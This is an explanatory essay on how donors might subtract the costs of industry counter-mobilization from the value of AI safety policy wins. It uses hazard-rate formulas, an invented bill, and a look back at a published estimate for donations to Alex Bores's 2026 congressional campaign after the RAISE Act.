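# Netting counter-mobilization costs against the value of AI safety policy wins

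## What does it mean to net backlash against a policy win?

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill to make AI companies write plans against the worst harms their systems could cause. The legislature passed it in 2025. That November, Bores was running for Congress and the governor had not yet signed the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, reported that month that Leading the Future had named Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat. Leading the Future was a new political group with more than $100 million from AI investors and executives. The governor later signed a changed version of the bill, and Bores lost his primary in June 2026.

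Suppose a donor had helped pay for the campaign behind that bill. Counter-mobilization is organizing, lobbying and political spending by opponents of AI safety rules. To net it against the win, the donor would estimate the losses from whatever counter-mobilization the bill provoked and subtract them from the law's value. This estimate is called the backlash term. It could be zero if the industry would have spent the same money anyway, or more than the law's whole value if the fight scares enough other legislators away from better bills.

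### The estimate before anyone subtracts anything

A cost-effectiveness estimate compares the good a project does with the money it costs. It counts only counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. A donor who funds work on a bill that was certain to pass therefore has no counterfactual impact on its passage. Because nobody knows in advance whether a bill will pass, the estimate uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

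Take an invented bill that would be worth $100 million to society as law. It has a 30 percent chance of passing. A $1 million grant to the campaign for it raises that chance to 40 percent. The grant has bought ten percentage points of a $100 million law, which is $10 million in expected value, or ten times its cost. (Donors who care mostly about catastrophe often count in reduced probability of disaster instead of dollars. The arithmetic is the same.)

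That looks like an excellent grant. It also assumes that the bill's opponents do nothing differently because of it.

### Who is on each side

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to a report at its launch in August 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). It has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, that campaigns on policy.

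The companies' own lobbyists work separately from the super PACs, and some started earlier. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules across the country, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded the rival super PAC network, Public First, to back candidates of both parties who favor AI regulation, and the AI company Anthropic is its main funder, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a database on political money. The Next Web reported in *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) that a smaller super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026 with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents.

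Safety advocacy groups, such as Encode AI, press legislators for rules and defend those rules afterwards. Their funding is part of the dispute. Fortune (2025) reported on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these groups, who traces much of the money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. She names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype's Jaan Tallinn among them.

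The AI industry is divided over regulation. Anthropic competes with OpenAI to sell AI models and funds the opposing side of the regulatory fight. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* notes that Anthropic's critics suspect it of wanting rules that would keep new competitors out.

### Four ways to lose value

The most visible loss is reversal, which can happen through repeal, replacement by a rule without the main duties, or preemption, where a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same matter. Preemption deserves the most attention because a single act of Congress could remove many states' rules at once. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that passed the House in 2025 and died in the Senate. A second attempt in Congress also failed, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*,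 and President Trump then took executive action against state AI laws. Reversal seldom removes all of a law's value, since a law reversed after five years has still had five years of effect.

Dilution is the weakening or delay of a rule that stays in force. It is harder to see because the law keeps its name and still counts as a win for its supporters. Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act shortly after Leading the Future's Democratic arm began running ads against Bores, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The timing suggests the ads may have influenced her, but it doesn't show that they did, since companies were lobbying in New York well before then. If the donor values the law based on its final, weakened text, that value already reflects any weakening bargained before signature, and subtracting it again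 counts it twice.

Harm to later rules may be the largest of the losses, and it leaves the least evidence because a bill that nobody introduces appears in no record of defeats. The political scientist Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, argues that the threat of a hostile reaction alone can make policymakers timid. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $10 million in 2024 against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a post that advises political donors, says that making an example of Porter scared Congress off crypto regulation. Carson evidently thinks Leading the Future would have the same effect if nobody countered it, since he told NOTUS that he wants politicians not to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep."

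Intimidation can fail, though. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. He campaigned openly against AI super PAC money, won a state Senate seat and said he would keep working on the issue, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The spillover on future wins, meaning the change that a campaign causes in the expected value of later rules, can therefore be positive or negative. Allowing only for negative spillover means assuming the sign of the effect instead of estimating it.

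The last loss is the money that advocates must spend to defend what they won. Public First put $15 million behind Bores against the other network's $8 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That $15 million is a cost of the RAISE Act only to the extent that the act caused the fight and the money would otherwise have done something useful. Public First's affiliated nonprofit said its fundraising surged in June 2026 because the super PAC attacks angered donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers have reason to say this, but if it is true, part of the defense money was new to the cause, and the loss is smaller than the sum spent. Defense also lowers the risk of reversal, so an estimate that counts defense spending as a loss should use the lower risk.

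### Caused, or coming anyway

Every one of these losses needs a second test, which is whether the advocacy caused it.

Opposition can follow from a policy win or from an attempt that fails. Once a law binds companies, they have compliance costs to escape and a named author to punish. But Patashnik's definition of a policy backlash covers an "attempted change" as well as a change. For example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, but Andreessen Horowitz had by then masterminded a campaign against it, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Advocates had no law to offset any harm that campaign did to them in later fights.

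Some opposition would have come anyway. It still affects the estimate by lowering the law's starting value, since a law that Congress will preempt regardless was never worth as much as one that stays in force. But the advocacy didn't cause this opposition, so it doesn't belong in the backlash term.

Suppose that passing the invented bill would provoke losses worth $20 million through reversal, dilution and defense costs. The grant raised the chance of passage by ten points, so a tenth of those losses, or $2 million, counts against it. Suppose also that the grant makes the campaign loud enough to alarm the industry whether or not the bill passes, and that this reduces the expected value of later bills by $5 million. All of that loss counts against the grant. The net benefit is now $10 million, less the $1 million grant, less $2 million, less $5 million, which leaves $2 million. If the industry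 would have done all this without the grant, the net benefit would be $9 million, assuming that the bill's $100 million value already accounted for the industry's response.

The $5 million cost of the alarm matters because the alarm is certain, while the grant raised the chance of a $100 million law by only 10 percentage points, which is worth $10 million. But if other donors would have run a campaign of about the same size anyway, they would have raised most of the alarm without this grant. A donor who adds the last million can therefore leave out most of that cost, although anyone judging whether the whole movement should have pushed the bill has to count it.

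Leading the Future's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, say they are reacting to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and call their own side the counterforce. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, went further and argued that donor-funded groups had manufactured public distrust of AI.

Safety advocates say they are the ones responding. Anthropic justified its first $20 million donation to Public First's nonprofit arm, in February 2026, by pointing to the "vast resources" that had gone to opponents of AI safeguards. The order of the launches fits this account. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future launched first and Public First followed months later to counter it. But this shows only which super PAC came first. Vlasto and Moffatt claim to be responding to the bills and the advocacy groups, which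 are older than either network.

Bores doubts that the industry needed provoking. He told NOTUS that for companies that might earn trillions, $100 million is like a venture capital investment. The industry's ties to Fairshake, the crypto campaign, also suggest this, since Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. *Countermobilization*, Patashnik's later book on the subject, holds that organized resistance needs motives, means and opportunities (as summarized by SoRelle, 2025). The crypto campaign had already supplied the means, and American government always supplies the opportunities because a bill can be stopped at many points. Safety advocates could have added the motive, but the evidence for this is mixed, because an industry with that much at stake might have expected regulation from somebody sooner or later.

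SoRelle also questions whether interest groups that mobilize to protect their resources are showing "backlash" or just doing ordinary politics. That is a fair objection to the scholarly category, but it changes nothing for the donor, because a company that coolly calculates what a bill would cost and spends accordingly is still spending because of the bill.

A middle possibility is that opponents would have spent the money anyway, but the RAISE Act determined whom they targeted. Induced spending, meaning opposition spending that would not have happened without the safety campaign or win, would then be zero. Yet other legislators would still have seen the author of a safety law become the first target, and any fear this caused them would belong in the estimate.

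### The other "AI backlash"

In 2026 news coverage, "AI backlash" usually has a different meaning than it does here. Sledge uses the word for voters' hostility to the industry, especially over data centers and jobs. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, used it for a reaction against Leading the Future, and told Axios that its attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning.

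This public backlash against AI raises the estimated value of a policy win, because it makes opposition money less frightening to politicians and can make a safety rule safer to defend. In a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried after the November election, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending. An analyst who read those headlines as evidence of counter-mobilization would subtract from the win's value when it may be right to add to it. How much to add is less clear, since a voter who is furious about a data center's water use may not be asking for safety plans from AI developers.

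## How does a backlash term enter a cost-effectiveness estimate?

The invented bill was worth $100 million as law, so a grant that raised its chance of passing by ten points was worth $10 million. The $100 million depends on how long the law lasts. Suppose it represents $10 million a year for ten years. If Congress repeals the law in year three, most of that value is lost, and the grant was worth much less than $10 million.

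An estimate that allows for this multiplies three quantities:

Gain = (change in the chance of enactment) × (value per year in force) × (expected years in force)

For the invented bill, the change in the chance of enactment is 0.1 and the value per year is $10 million. Expected years in force requires a little more calculation.

### How long the rule lasts

The hazard rate is the chance per year that opponents reverse a rule still in force. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the rule survives for t years is e^(−ht), where e is the constant 2.718. Adding up that chance over the whole period from enactment to a horizon T gives:

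Expected years in force = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

The horizon is when the analyst stops counting, usually because the rule will no longer matter. Ten years is short for most laws but may be long for one about AI models. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, summarizes an economics paper on how long the results of US state referendums last. He suggests that new technology, such as transformative AI, may end a policy's usefulness before politics does.

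With a ten-year horizon, the invented bill comes out like this:

| Hazard rate | Chance of lasting ten years | Expected years in force | Value of the ten-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10.0 | $10.0 million |
| 5% | 61% | 7.9 | $7.9 million |
| 10% | 37% | 6.3 | $6.3 million |
| 20% | 14% | 4.3 | $4.3 million |

Doubling the hazard rate from 5 to 10 percent reduces the value by only about a fifth, because the law delivers much of its benefit before opponents would have reversed it at either rate. Over fifty years, the same doubling cuts expected years by nearly half, from 18.4 to 9.9. A donor who thinks an AI rule will be obsolete in a decade therefore stands to lose less from reversal than one who hopes it will be permanent.

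The backlash term includes only the part of the hazard that the campaign caused. If the law would have faced a 5 percent hazard anyway and the campaign raised it to 10 percent, the backlash term for reversal is about $1.55 million, the difference between those two rows.

A constant hazard rate is convenient but probably wrong. Freitas-Groff compared referendums that barely passed with referendums that barely failed, and found that the effect of passing fades fastest in the early decades and much more slowly later. Suppose a law faces a hazard of 20 percent a year for two years, while its opponents are angry and organized, and 2 percent a year for the next eight. Its chance of lasting ten years is 57 percent, the same as under a steady hazard of 5.6 percent. But its expected time in force over those ten years is 6.6 years rather than 7.7, because reversals tend to come earlier.

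The effect of a win fades because some wins are repealed, and also because supporters who lose a vote try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied local referendums on land conservation and found that places where one barely failed went on to pass about 0.28 more of them than places where one barely passed. So part of a win's effect is only to bring forward a policy that would have passed later anyway.

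To include this in the formula, let g be the chance per year that legislators enact the rule when it is missing. The gap between winning now and losing now then closes at the rate h + g, so h + g replaces h. This assumes that a reversed rule is as likely to come back as a defeated one is to pass. If h and g are both 10 percent, the win is worth 4.3 expected years instead of 6.3. The examples below set g at zero to keep the arithmetic short, which overstates the grant's value.

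Dilution lowers the law's value per year. If lobbyists strip out provisions that carried 30 percent of that value, then at a 10 percent hazard the rest is worth 4.4 years of the full text, about the same loss as doubling the hazard to 20 percent. Delay shortens the time the law is in force by making it start later. In *Delay on the Path to the Endangered Species List*, Ando (1998) applied duration analysis, the family of methods that hazard rates come from, to US Fish and Wildlife Service decisions between 1990 and 1994 and found that public opposition could substantially slow a listing. If opponents delayed the invented law by two years, its expected years in force would fall from 6.3 to 5.5, assuming that nobody repealed it before it started.

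### What happens to later rules

The spillover on future wins has its own formula, written here for the case where the spillover is harmful:

Loss = (chance that the attempt triggers counter-mobilization) × (proportional cut in future wins) × (value of future wins)

Future wins are all the later rules the donor hopes to see. This example assumes they are worth $500 million, which is fifty times what the invented law delivers in a year. That equals the value of five such laws that each last the full decade, or about eight if each has a 10 percent chance of ending each year. The example also assumes a 50 percent chance of triggering counter-mobilization.

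Each percentage point cut from future wins then costs an expected $2.5 million. At a 10 percent hazard, the grant's gain was $6.3 million, so a cut of about 2.5 percentage points erases it.

That cut is very small. If eight laws were on the way, it would amount to losing a fifth of one law, too little for anyone to find in a legislative record. The threshold is so low because the donor gets credit for only a tenth of one law while putting every later law at some risk. If the campaign instead had the same 50 percent chance of raising the value of future wins by 2.5 percent, perhaps by showing other legislators that such a bill can pass, the grant would be worth twice as much as one with no effect on future wins.

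The result therefore depends heavily on the value of future wins, which is the least known number in the estimate. A donor who expects later rules worth half a law, or $50 million, can tolerate a 25 percent cut before the gain disappears. Oddly, pessimists about future AI policy have less reason to worry about counter-mobilization than optimists do, because they expect less future value that could be lost.

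Defense spending goes on the cost side:

Net benefit = gain − loss − cost of the campaign − expected defense spending

Suppose that passing the law would start a fight that costs advocates $10 million, which they would otherwise have spent on equally useful work. The grant is responsible for a tenth of that, or $1 million. Subtracting both this and the $1 million grant itself leaves $4.3 million of the gain. A cut in future wins of about 1.7 percent, down from 2.5 percent, would then bring the net benefit to zero.

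The defense could still be an excellent use of money. If it lowers the hazard from 20 to 10 percent, it adds two expected years, worth $20 million, to a law that has already passed.

### A discount shrinks the estimate and a subtraction can reverse it

Reversal works as a discount that multiplies the gain by some fraction, so it can't make a positive gain negative. Even at an extreme hazard rate of 100 percent, the invented law would last one expected year and the ten-point gain would be worth about $1 million. The donor may have wasted the grant, but the law would have done no harm. A flat percentage deduction from the total, such as 10 percent for counter-mobilization, can't make the total negative either.

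Spillover is subtracted from the gain and can exceed it. Including only a reversal discount in an estimate therefore rules out, before anyone has looked at the evidence, the possibility that the campaign made things worse.

Many estimates take this form. An undated spreadsheet, *CEA 13% point tax increase*, estimates the value of a campaign for higher tobacco taxes in Mongolia. Its annual discount rate of 27.2 percent is the sum of a 1 percent chance of policy reversal, a 22 percent chance that the government would have passed the law without the campaign, 4 percent for economic discounting, and 0.2 percent for the decline in smoking that would happen anyway. The 22 percent is the number of past tax increases divided by the number of years since 1996. The spreadsheet has no term for the campaign's possible effect on later health laws.

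If the tobacco industry fought back hard and the chance of reversal were 10 percent a year instead of 1, the total rate would rise to 36.2 percent and a steady stream of benefits would lose about a quarter of its value. In the spreadsheet, benefits are more than 600 times the combined costs of the charity and the government, so losing a quarter would hardly matter, and no reversal rate could make the tax campaign look harmful.

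Analysts have understandable reasons to stop at the discount. Repeals have dates, so they can be counted, and the spreadsheet usually has a place for a discount rate already. Freitas-Groff says that people typically credit a policy win with about five extra years, a single number that accounts for both reversal and later passage. Research on persistence has also concentrated on the policy itself, so analysts have much less to draw on when estimating spillover to other policies. Freitas-Groff found suggestive signs that a policy provokes a small reaction, but he looked only at effects on the same policy. His data could show whether a ban on one type of hen cage led to a ban on another type, but not whether it led to other animal welfare laws.

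An analyst who leaves spillover out because its sign is unknown is in effect estimating it at zero. Zero may be a reasonable middle guess, but the range around it is very wide. The analyst should report that range, because a few percentage points in either direction matter more than almost any other entry.

The two forms also overlap more than the formulas suggest. When the hazard on the invented law alone rose from 5 to 10 percent, the loss was about $1.55 million. But if the campaign provokes a permanent opposition that also doubles the hazard for every later AI law, and the $500 million assumed a 5 percent hazard, future wins lose about a fifth of their value, or $98 million. At a 50 percent chance, that is an expected loss of $49 million, nearly eight times the gain. An analyst who uses a higher hazard rate therefore has to decide which laws it applies to. A lawsuit against one badly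 drafted statute threatens that statute, while a well-funded push for federal preemption threatens all current and future state laws on the subject.

### Three modelling errors

The most common mistake is probably to count all opposition as caused by the campaign. Suppose opposition will cut future wins by 4 percent whatever advocates do, and there is a 50 percent chance that the campaign raises this to 5 percent. An analyst who attributes the full 5 percent to the campaign, at that 50 percent chance, gets an expected loss of $12.5 million and concludes that the grant did harm. But the campaign is responsible for only one of the five points, so the expected loss it caused is $2.5 million, and the grant still comes out $3.8 million ahead before costs.

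The estimate should also count only the campaign's effect on the chance of counter-mobilization. If an opposing super PAC had a 40 percent chance of forming without the campaign and a 50 percent chance with it, the estimate should use the increase of 10 percentage points.

Another mistake is to count the same loss as both reversal and spillover, which happens easily with preemption. For example, an analyst might value future wins as all the rules the state will have on its books over the next decade, including the present law. If Congress preempts that law, the estimate subtracts its lost years twice, once through fewer expected years in force and again through the cut in future wins. Preemption can still cause two real losses, because it ends the present law and also rules out later ones. An analyst can separate these losses by listing each rule with the years it would have been in force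 and checking that no year of any rule is subtracted twice.

In the land conservation referendums, places that barely passed a measure went on to pass fewer than places where one barely failed. The places that passed one probably already had what they wanted, although the drop could be mistaken for harmful spillover. An estimate that includes the rate of later passage already accounts for this drop.

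The remaining error is to subtract the harm from counter-mobilization only when the campaign succeeds. Bills that fail can also provoke organized opposition, as California's SB 1047 did, and the hypothetical bill has a 60 percent chance of failing even with the grant.

Assuming that the loss follows only from enactment produces a large error. In the case where a 2.5 percent cut in future wins costs $6.3 million, the loss cancels the gain. But because the grant raises the chance of enactment by ten percentage points, an analyst who makes this assumption counts only a tenth of the loss against it, about $0.6 million. The grant then seems to be worth $5.7 million when it is worth nothing. The tobacco tax spreadsheet leaves out this kind of loss altogether. In it, a charity whose campaign hasn't succeeded within three years stops and loses only the money it has spent.

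The correction matters most for long shots. Suppose the grant had raised the chance of passage by two points instead of ten but had alarmed the industry just as much. The gain would fall to $1.3 million and the loss would stay the same, so a cut of half a percent in future wins would cancel the gain.

### Why opponents respond

So far the chance of triggering counter-mobilization has been a number picked for convenience. Economic theory gives some guidance about when that chance should be high.

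The standard model comes from *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983), which deals with taxes and subsidies. One group wants a subsidy, another would pay the tax for it, and both put pressure on the government. The outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much extra pressure increases influence, how many people are in each group, and the policy's deadweight cost, which is the part of the payers' loss that nobody else gains. If a tax costs the payers $100 million and the recipients gain only $70 million, the deadweight cost is $30 million.

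In Becker's model, a higher deadweight cost makes the payers apply more political pressure and the recipients less. The payers lose more for every dollar the recipients get, so they have more reason to fight than the recipients do. A subsidy is a fairly close analogy for an AI safety rule, because developers pay and the public receives lower risk. A reporting duty that costs developers money without making anyone safer is all deadweight cost, so adding one to a bill gives opponents a reason to spend against it without benefiting supporters.

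Some evidence for this comes from taxation. In *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, Becker and Mulligan (2003) found that, across a broad sample of countries from 1973 to 1990, broad-based taxes with fairly flat rates went together with larger governments. Their explanation is that taxpayers resist efficient taxes less. A correlation across countries can have other causes, and safety rules differ greatly from tax systems. Still, the finding suggests that resistance to a rule depends on how it imposes its costs as well as on how large they are.

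The number of opponents who share the cost also matters. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes a hypothetical pollution rule that would cost ten large companies $8 million each. Each company would notice the loss and could easily pay a lobbyist to try to avoid it. If the same rule gave every American a dollar's worth of cleaner air, the total benefit would be about four times the cost, but hardly anyone would write a letter about it.

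Dickinson (2026) applies this old argument of Mancur Olson's to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article that opposes most technology-specific legislation. But he expects the largest technology companies to use their advantage to shape the rules in their favor. If he is right, an estimate should put more weight on dilution and less on reversal, since a company has little reason to seek repeal of a rule it has shaped to suit itself.

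A company deciding whether to fight can do its own cost-effectiveness estimate. Opposition is worth paying for when it costs less than the fall in the bill's chance of passing, multiplied by what the bill would cost the company. Suppose $5 million of lobbying lowers that chance by five points. Against a liability law that would cost the industry $1 billion, the lobbying saves $50 million in expectation, and the industry should spend it. Against a symbolic rule that would cost $20 million in paperwork, it saves $1 million, and the industry should leave the rule alone. (Economists call the relation between each side's spending and its chance of winning a contest function. The five points here are invented.)

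The quantities in the net benefit formula are therefore not independent. A bill that credibly threatens profits should have a higher trigger chance, a higher hazard rate and a lower chance of passing. An analyst who raises the value per year to reflect a tougher bill, without adjusting the other quantities, will overestimate the bill's net benefit. Opposition depends on the bill's cost to industry, however, not its benefit to the public, so a rule that prevents a great deal of harm at little expense to developers should provoke relatively little opposition for its value.

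The backlash term depends on the cost that opponents expect, which may differ from the cost they would actually face. Resources' *The Politics of Protecting Species* reports Ando's observation that interest groups' expectations about protecting a species may depend on their ideology and wealth. AI investors who believe that any safety law will lead to heavy regulation will fight a mild law as if it were severe.

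Becker's model also has each group adjust its pressure in response to the other's. This part matters most to a donor because it implies that advocacy itself, apart from the content of any bill, can provoke opposition, but it also has less support. Ando (2003), in *Do Interest Groups Compete*, tested it on proposed additions to the endangered species list. She found that groups responded to the costs and benefits at stake for them, but found no support for the idea that pressure from one side rises or falls with pressure from the other.

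If AI companies behave the same way, they react mainly to the text of a bill, not to the size of the campaign behind it. Adding money to a campaign for an existing bill would then provoke little opposition, while paying for the drafting of a harsher bill could provoke a lot. But Ando had limited data, so the failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Fights over a species listing also involve far less money than fights over AI, and an industry with a super PAC watches its opponents closely.

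The RAISE Act doesn't fit the simple version of the theory well. Writing safety plans should cost a large AI developer very little compared with what Leading the Future has raised, so the burden of that one law can't explain the size of the fund. Opponents may have been fighting the costlier laws they expected to follow, in which case most of the damage to advocates falls on future wins and a reversal discount would miss it. Or opponents may have been going to raise the money whatever New York did, in which case most of it was not a response to the Act.

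## What have published estimates assumed, and how did one turn out?

On October 20, 2025, Alex Bores announced that he was running for Congress. The same day, Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025). He urged people worried about AI to give to Bores's campaign and showed the arithmetic behind his advice, including a deduction for what opponents might spend in response. Voters decided the race eight months later, so we can now compare his estimate with what happened.

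The estimate concerns a candidate instead of a bill, but it works like the grant for the invented law.

### What $85,000 would buy

Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning. He estimated that raising that chance by one percentage point would take an extra $85,000 on launch day, or $105,000 later in 2025. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that the true launch-day figure was between $40,000 and $170,000.

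The Manhattan district is so safely Democratic that the primary decides who goes to Congress. An extra donation changes the outcome only if Bores would otherwise have narrowly lost the primary. Neyman put the chance of a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent. He guessed that each extra vote would cost $300 in advertising, triple his usual figure for a primary, because he expected a well-funded race and advertising in New York is expensive. At that rate, $300,000 would win 1,000 more votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at a cost of about $190,000 per point.

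Besides paying for ads, early money can help a candidate win endorsements, because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look as if they can win. A large early total can also keep rivals out of the race. Neyman therefore counted a dollar given on launch day as worth $2.50 given in 2026, and a dollar given later in 2025 as worth $2. This lowers the price of a point to about $75,000 for launch-day donations and $95,000 for later 2025 donations. Allowing for opposition spending raises those figures to $85,000 and $105,000.

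He separately estimated that a Bores victory would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) by about 1 in 5,000. He thought that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower that risk by five percentage points. He credited Congress with a tenth of the government's influence and thought Bores might make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He then doubled the result because Bores might later do as much good in another office, such as a cabinet post. An $85,000 donation buys a hundredth of that reduction, or 1 in 500,000.

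The amount of opposition needed to change a donor's mind depends on where else the money could go. Neyman rated giving to Bores two to three times better than the next-best political donation, so losing another half to two-thirds of the value would have made them equal. In a December note, he rated giving to Bores about 25 times better than giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that funds AI safety work, so it would have taken a 96 percent loss to make those two equal. Neyman mentioned that Leading the Future had by then named Bores its first target, but he didn't revise his allowance for it.

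### The allowance for opposition

Neyman worked out the allowance for an extra $1 million raised on launch day. He thought there was an 80 percent chance that the super PAC would target Bores even if Bores raised very little. In that case, he guessed, the extra million would lead it to spend about $300,000 more. He also included a 5 percent chance that the extra million would draw in a super PAC that would otherwise have stayed out, which would then spend about $2 million.

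He counted each of those dollars as a quarter of a donated dollar. Super PAC money can't help a candidate look strong to endorsers in the way early donations do, and a super PAC may not coordinate with a campaign. The sum is then:

(0.80 × $300,000 ÷ 4) + (0.05 × $2,000,000 ÷ 4) = $60,000 + $25,000 = $85,000

That is 8.5 percent of the million, which Neyman raised to 10 percent to account for two other effects. Whatever the super PAC spends against Bores it can't spend elsewhere, which lowers the harm a little. But a Bores defeat would make the super PAC look frightening, which raises it.

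The form of this calculation is sound because it counts only the opposition spending that the donation provokes. The expected amount is $340,000 for the extra $1 million, or 34 cents per dollar donated. The calculation treats a donation as worthless if each dollar provokes $4 of opposition, so 34 cents of opposition cancels 8.5% of the donation's value.

The factor of four compares super PAC money with *early* donations, and Neyman estimated that a launch-day dollar was worth two and a half ordinary ones. Super PAC money would be only 1.6 times less effective than a dollar given in 2026. The same 34 cents of induced spending would then cancel about 21 percent of the donation, and the break-even value would fall from $4 to $1.60. A donor who gave in the spring of 2026 and relied on the 10 percent estimate would have been too optimistic, unless late gifts provoked less opposition than early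 ones.

The allowance also covers little beyond the race itself. It accounts for harm to later AI rules only through the adjustment from 8.5 to 10 percent. Neyman expected a Bores win to encourage other legislators to sponsor safety bills, and he didn't put a number on that either.

Neyman analyzed a different kind of retaliation much more thoroughly. Political donations are public, and he believed that the Trump administration was probably holding gifts to Democrats against applicants for some government jobs. He estimated a 20 percent chance that donating would prevent an AI governance researcher from getting a government job that the researcher later seriously sought. If a researcher has an even chance of seeking such a job and would do 3 percent as much good in it as Bores would do in office, the expected loss is 0.3 percent of the value of a Bores victory. Neyman put the gain from a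 policy of giving $7,000 to Bores and to similar candidates later at about 0.2 percent, so this researcher should not donate. Neyman gave that advice to some junior policy researchers. He could reach it because he subtracted the career harm from the gain, whereas he treated the super PAC as a discount.

### Dickens's check

Three weeks later, Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the model with ranges instead of single numbers. He found most of Neyman's choices reasonable, but his 50 percent interval for the price of a point was wide, from $36,000 to $380,000. He inferred that Neyman's equivalent interval, for donations after launch day, would be $49,000 to $210,000.

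Dickens thought the 10 percent allowance was too low. He considered it quite likely that money for Bores would bring out money against him, though he agreed that super PAC dollars do less. He had no evidence for a better figure, so he centered his own range on 10 percent too. The cost of winning a vote was by far the most important input, and he recommended that anyone improving the model start there. The next two were this allowance and the multiplier for early money, both of which he described as "completely made up".

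Such a ranking depends on the ranges the modeler chooses. Dickens believed that his middle ranges for the two invented inputs each spanned less than a factor of ten. A range of that width around 10 percent assigns very little probability to a donation provoking enough opposition to cancel its benefit. His wide interval therefore mostly reflects doubt about what ads can do, and a donor can learn little from it about how wrong the allowance itself might be.

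He also checked only the price of a point, not the 1 in 5,000 figure, which Neyman considered equally important and much less precise.

### What happened in the race

Neyman was right that the super PAC would probably get involved, but Leading the Future's $8 million was four times the $2 million he had allowed for. He based his figure on the 2024 record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Fairshake spent $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in New York. Fairshake had also spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, so the same record could have supported a far larger guess.

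Even so, Bores had more outside money behind him than against him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million, including $15 million from Public First. The winner, Micah Lasher, another state legislator, had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman.

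Lasher took 39 percent of the vote and Bores 35, with most ballots counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Neyman's central guess in October had been 35 percent for Lasher and 25 for Bores. Bores lost, as Neyman had thought he probably would, but by a smaller margin than Neyman had guessed.

The Information reported a margin of about 5,000 votes, five times the 1,000-vote window in Neyman's model. At $300 a vote, closing the gap would have taken another $1.5 million in donations. By April 2026, Neyman estimated in his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that a $3,500 donation, the legal maximum for the primary, would win about five votes, down from 12 in his original figures. At that rate, $700 a vote, closing the gap would have cost $3.5 million.

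The fall from 12 votes to five matters more than the 10 percent allowance. Neyman attributed it to a somewhat lower general opinion of campaign spending and to outside groups spending far more than he expected, which meant each further dollar bought less. Together these cut the value of a donation by about 60 percent, though a closer race then raised it by about half. With the launch-day bonus also gone, a point now cost nearly $350,000.

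The October model had no term for this crowding. Opposition can reduce the value of a donation by taking votes away and by making the remaining votes more expensive to win. Friendly spending also makes votes more expensive, so if Public First spent $15 million because Leading the Future attacked, the attack made ordinary donations less useful partly by bringing in Bores's allies. It is unclear how much of the 60 percent was due to the opposition, since Neyman didn't separate its effect from that of his change of mind about campaign spending.

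### Running the allowance again

The simplest way to correct Neyman's estimate for the actual $8 million is to keep his probabilities and quadruple all his spending guesses. The extra $300,000 becomes $1.2 million, the $2 million becomes $8 million, and the allowance rises from 8.5 to 34 percent.

A more direct approach is to ask what share of the $8 million an extra $1 million of donations caused. The table shows how much of the donation's value the opposition would cancel, for a launch-day donation and for one in 2026.

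| Share of the $8 million caused by the extra $1 million | Induced spending | Value lost, launch-day donation | Value lost, 2026 donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | $0.4 million | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | $0.8 million | 20% | 50% |
| 25% | $2 million | 50% | 125% |
| 50% | $4 million | 100% | 250% |

Neyman's estimate of a 10 percent offset is right for launch-day donors if their extra million caused a twentieth of the attack money. If it caused half, the offset was 100 percent and their donations gave Bores no net help. With an offset above 100 percent, donations lower his chance of winning.

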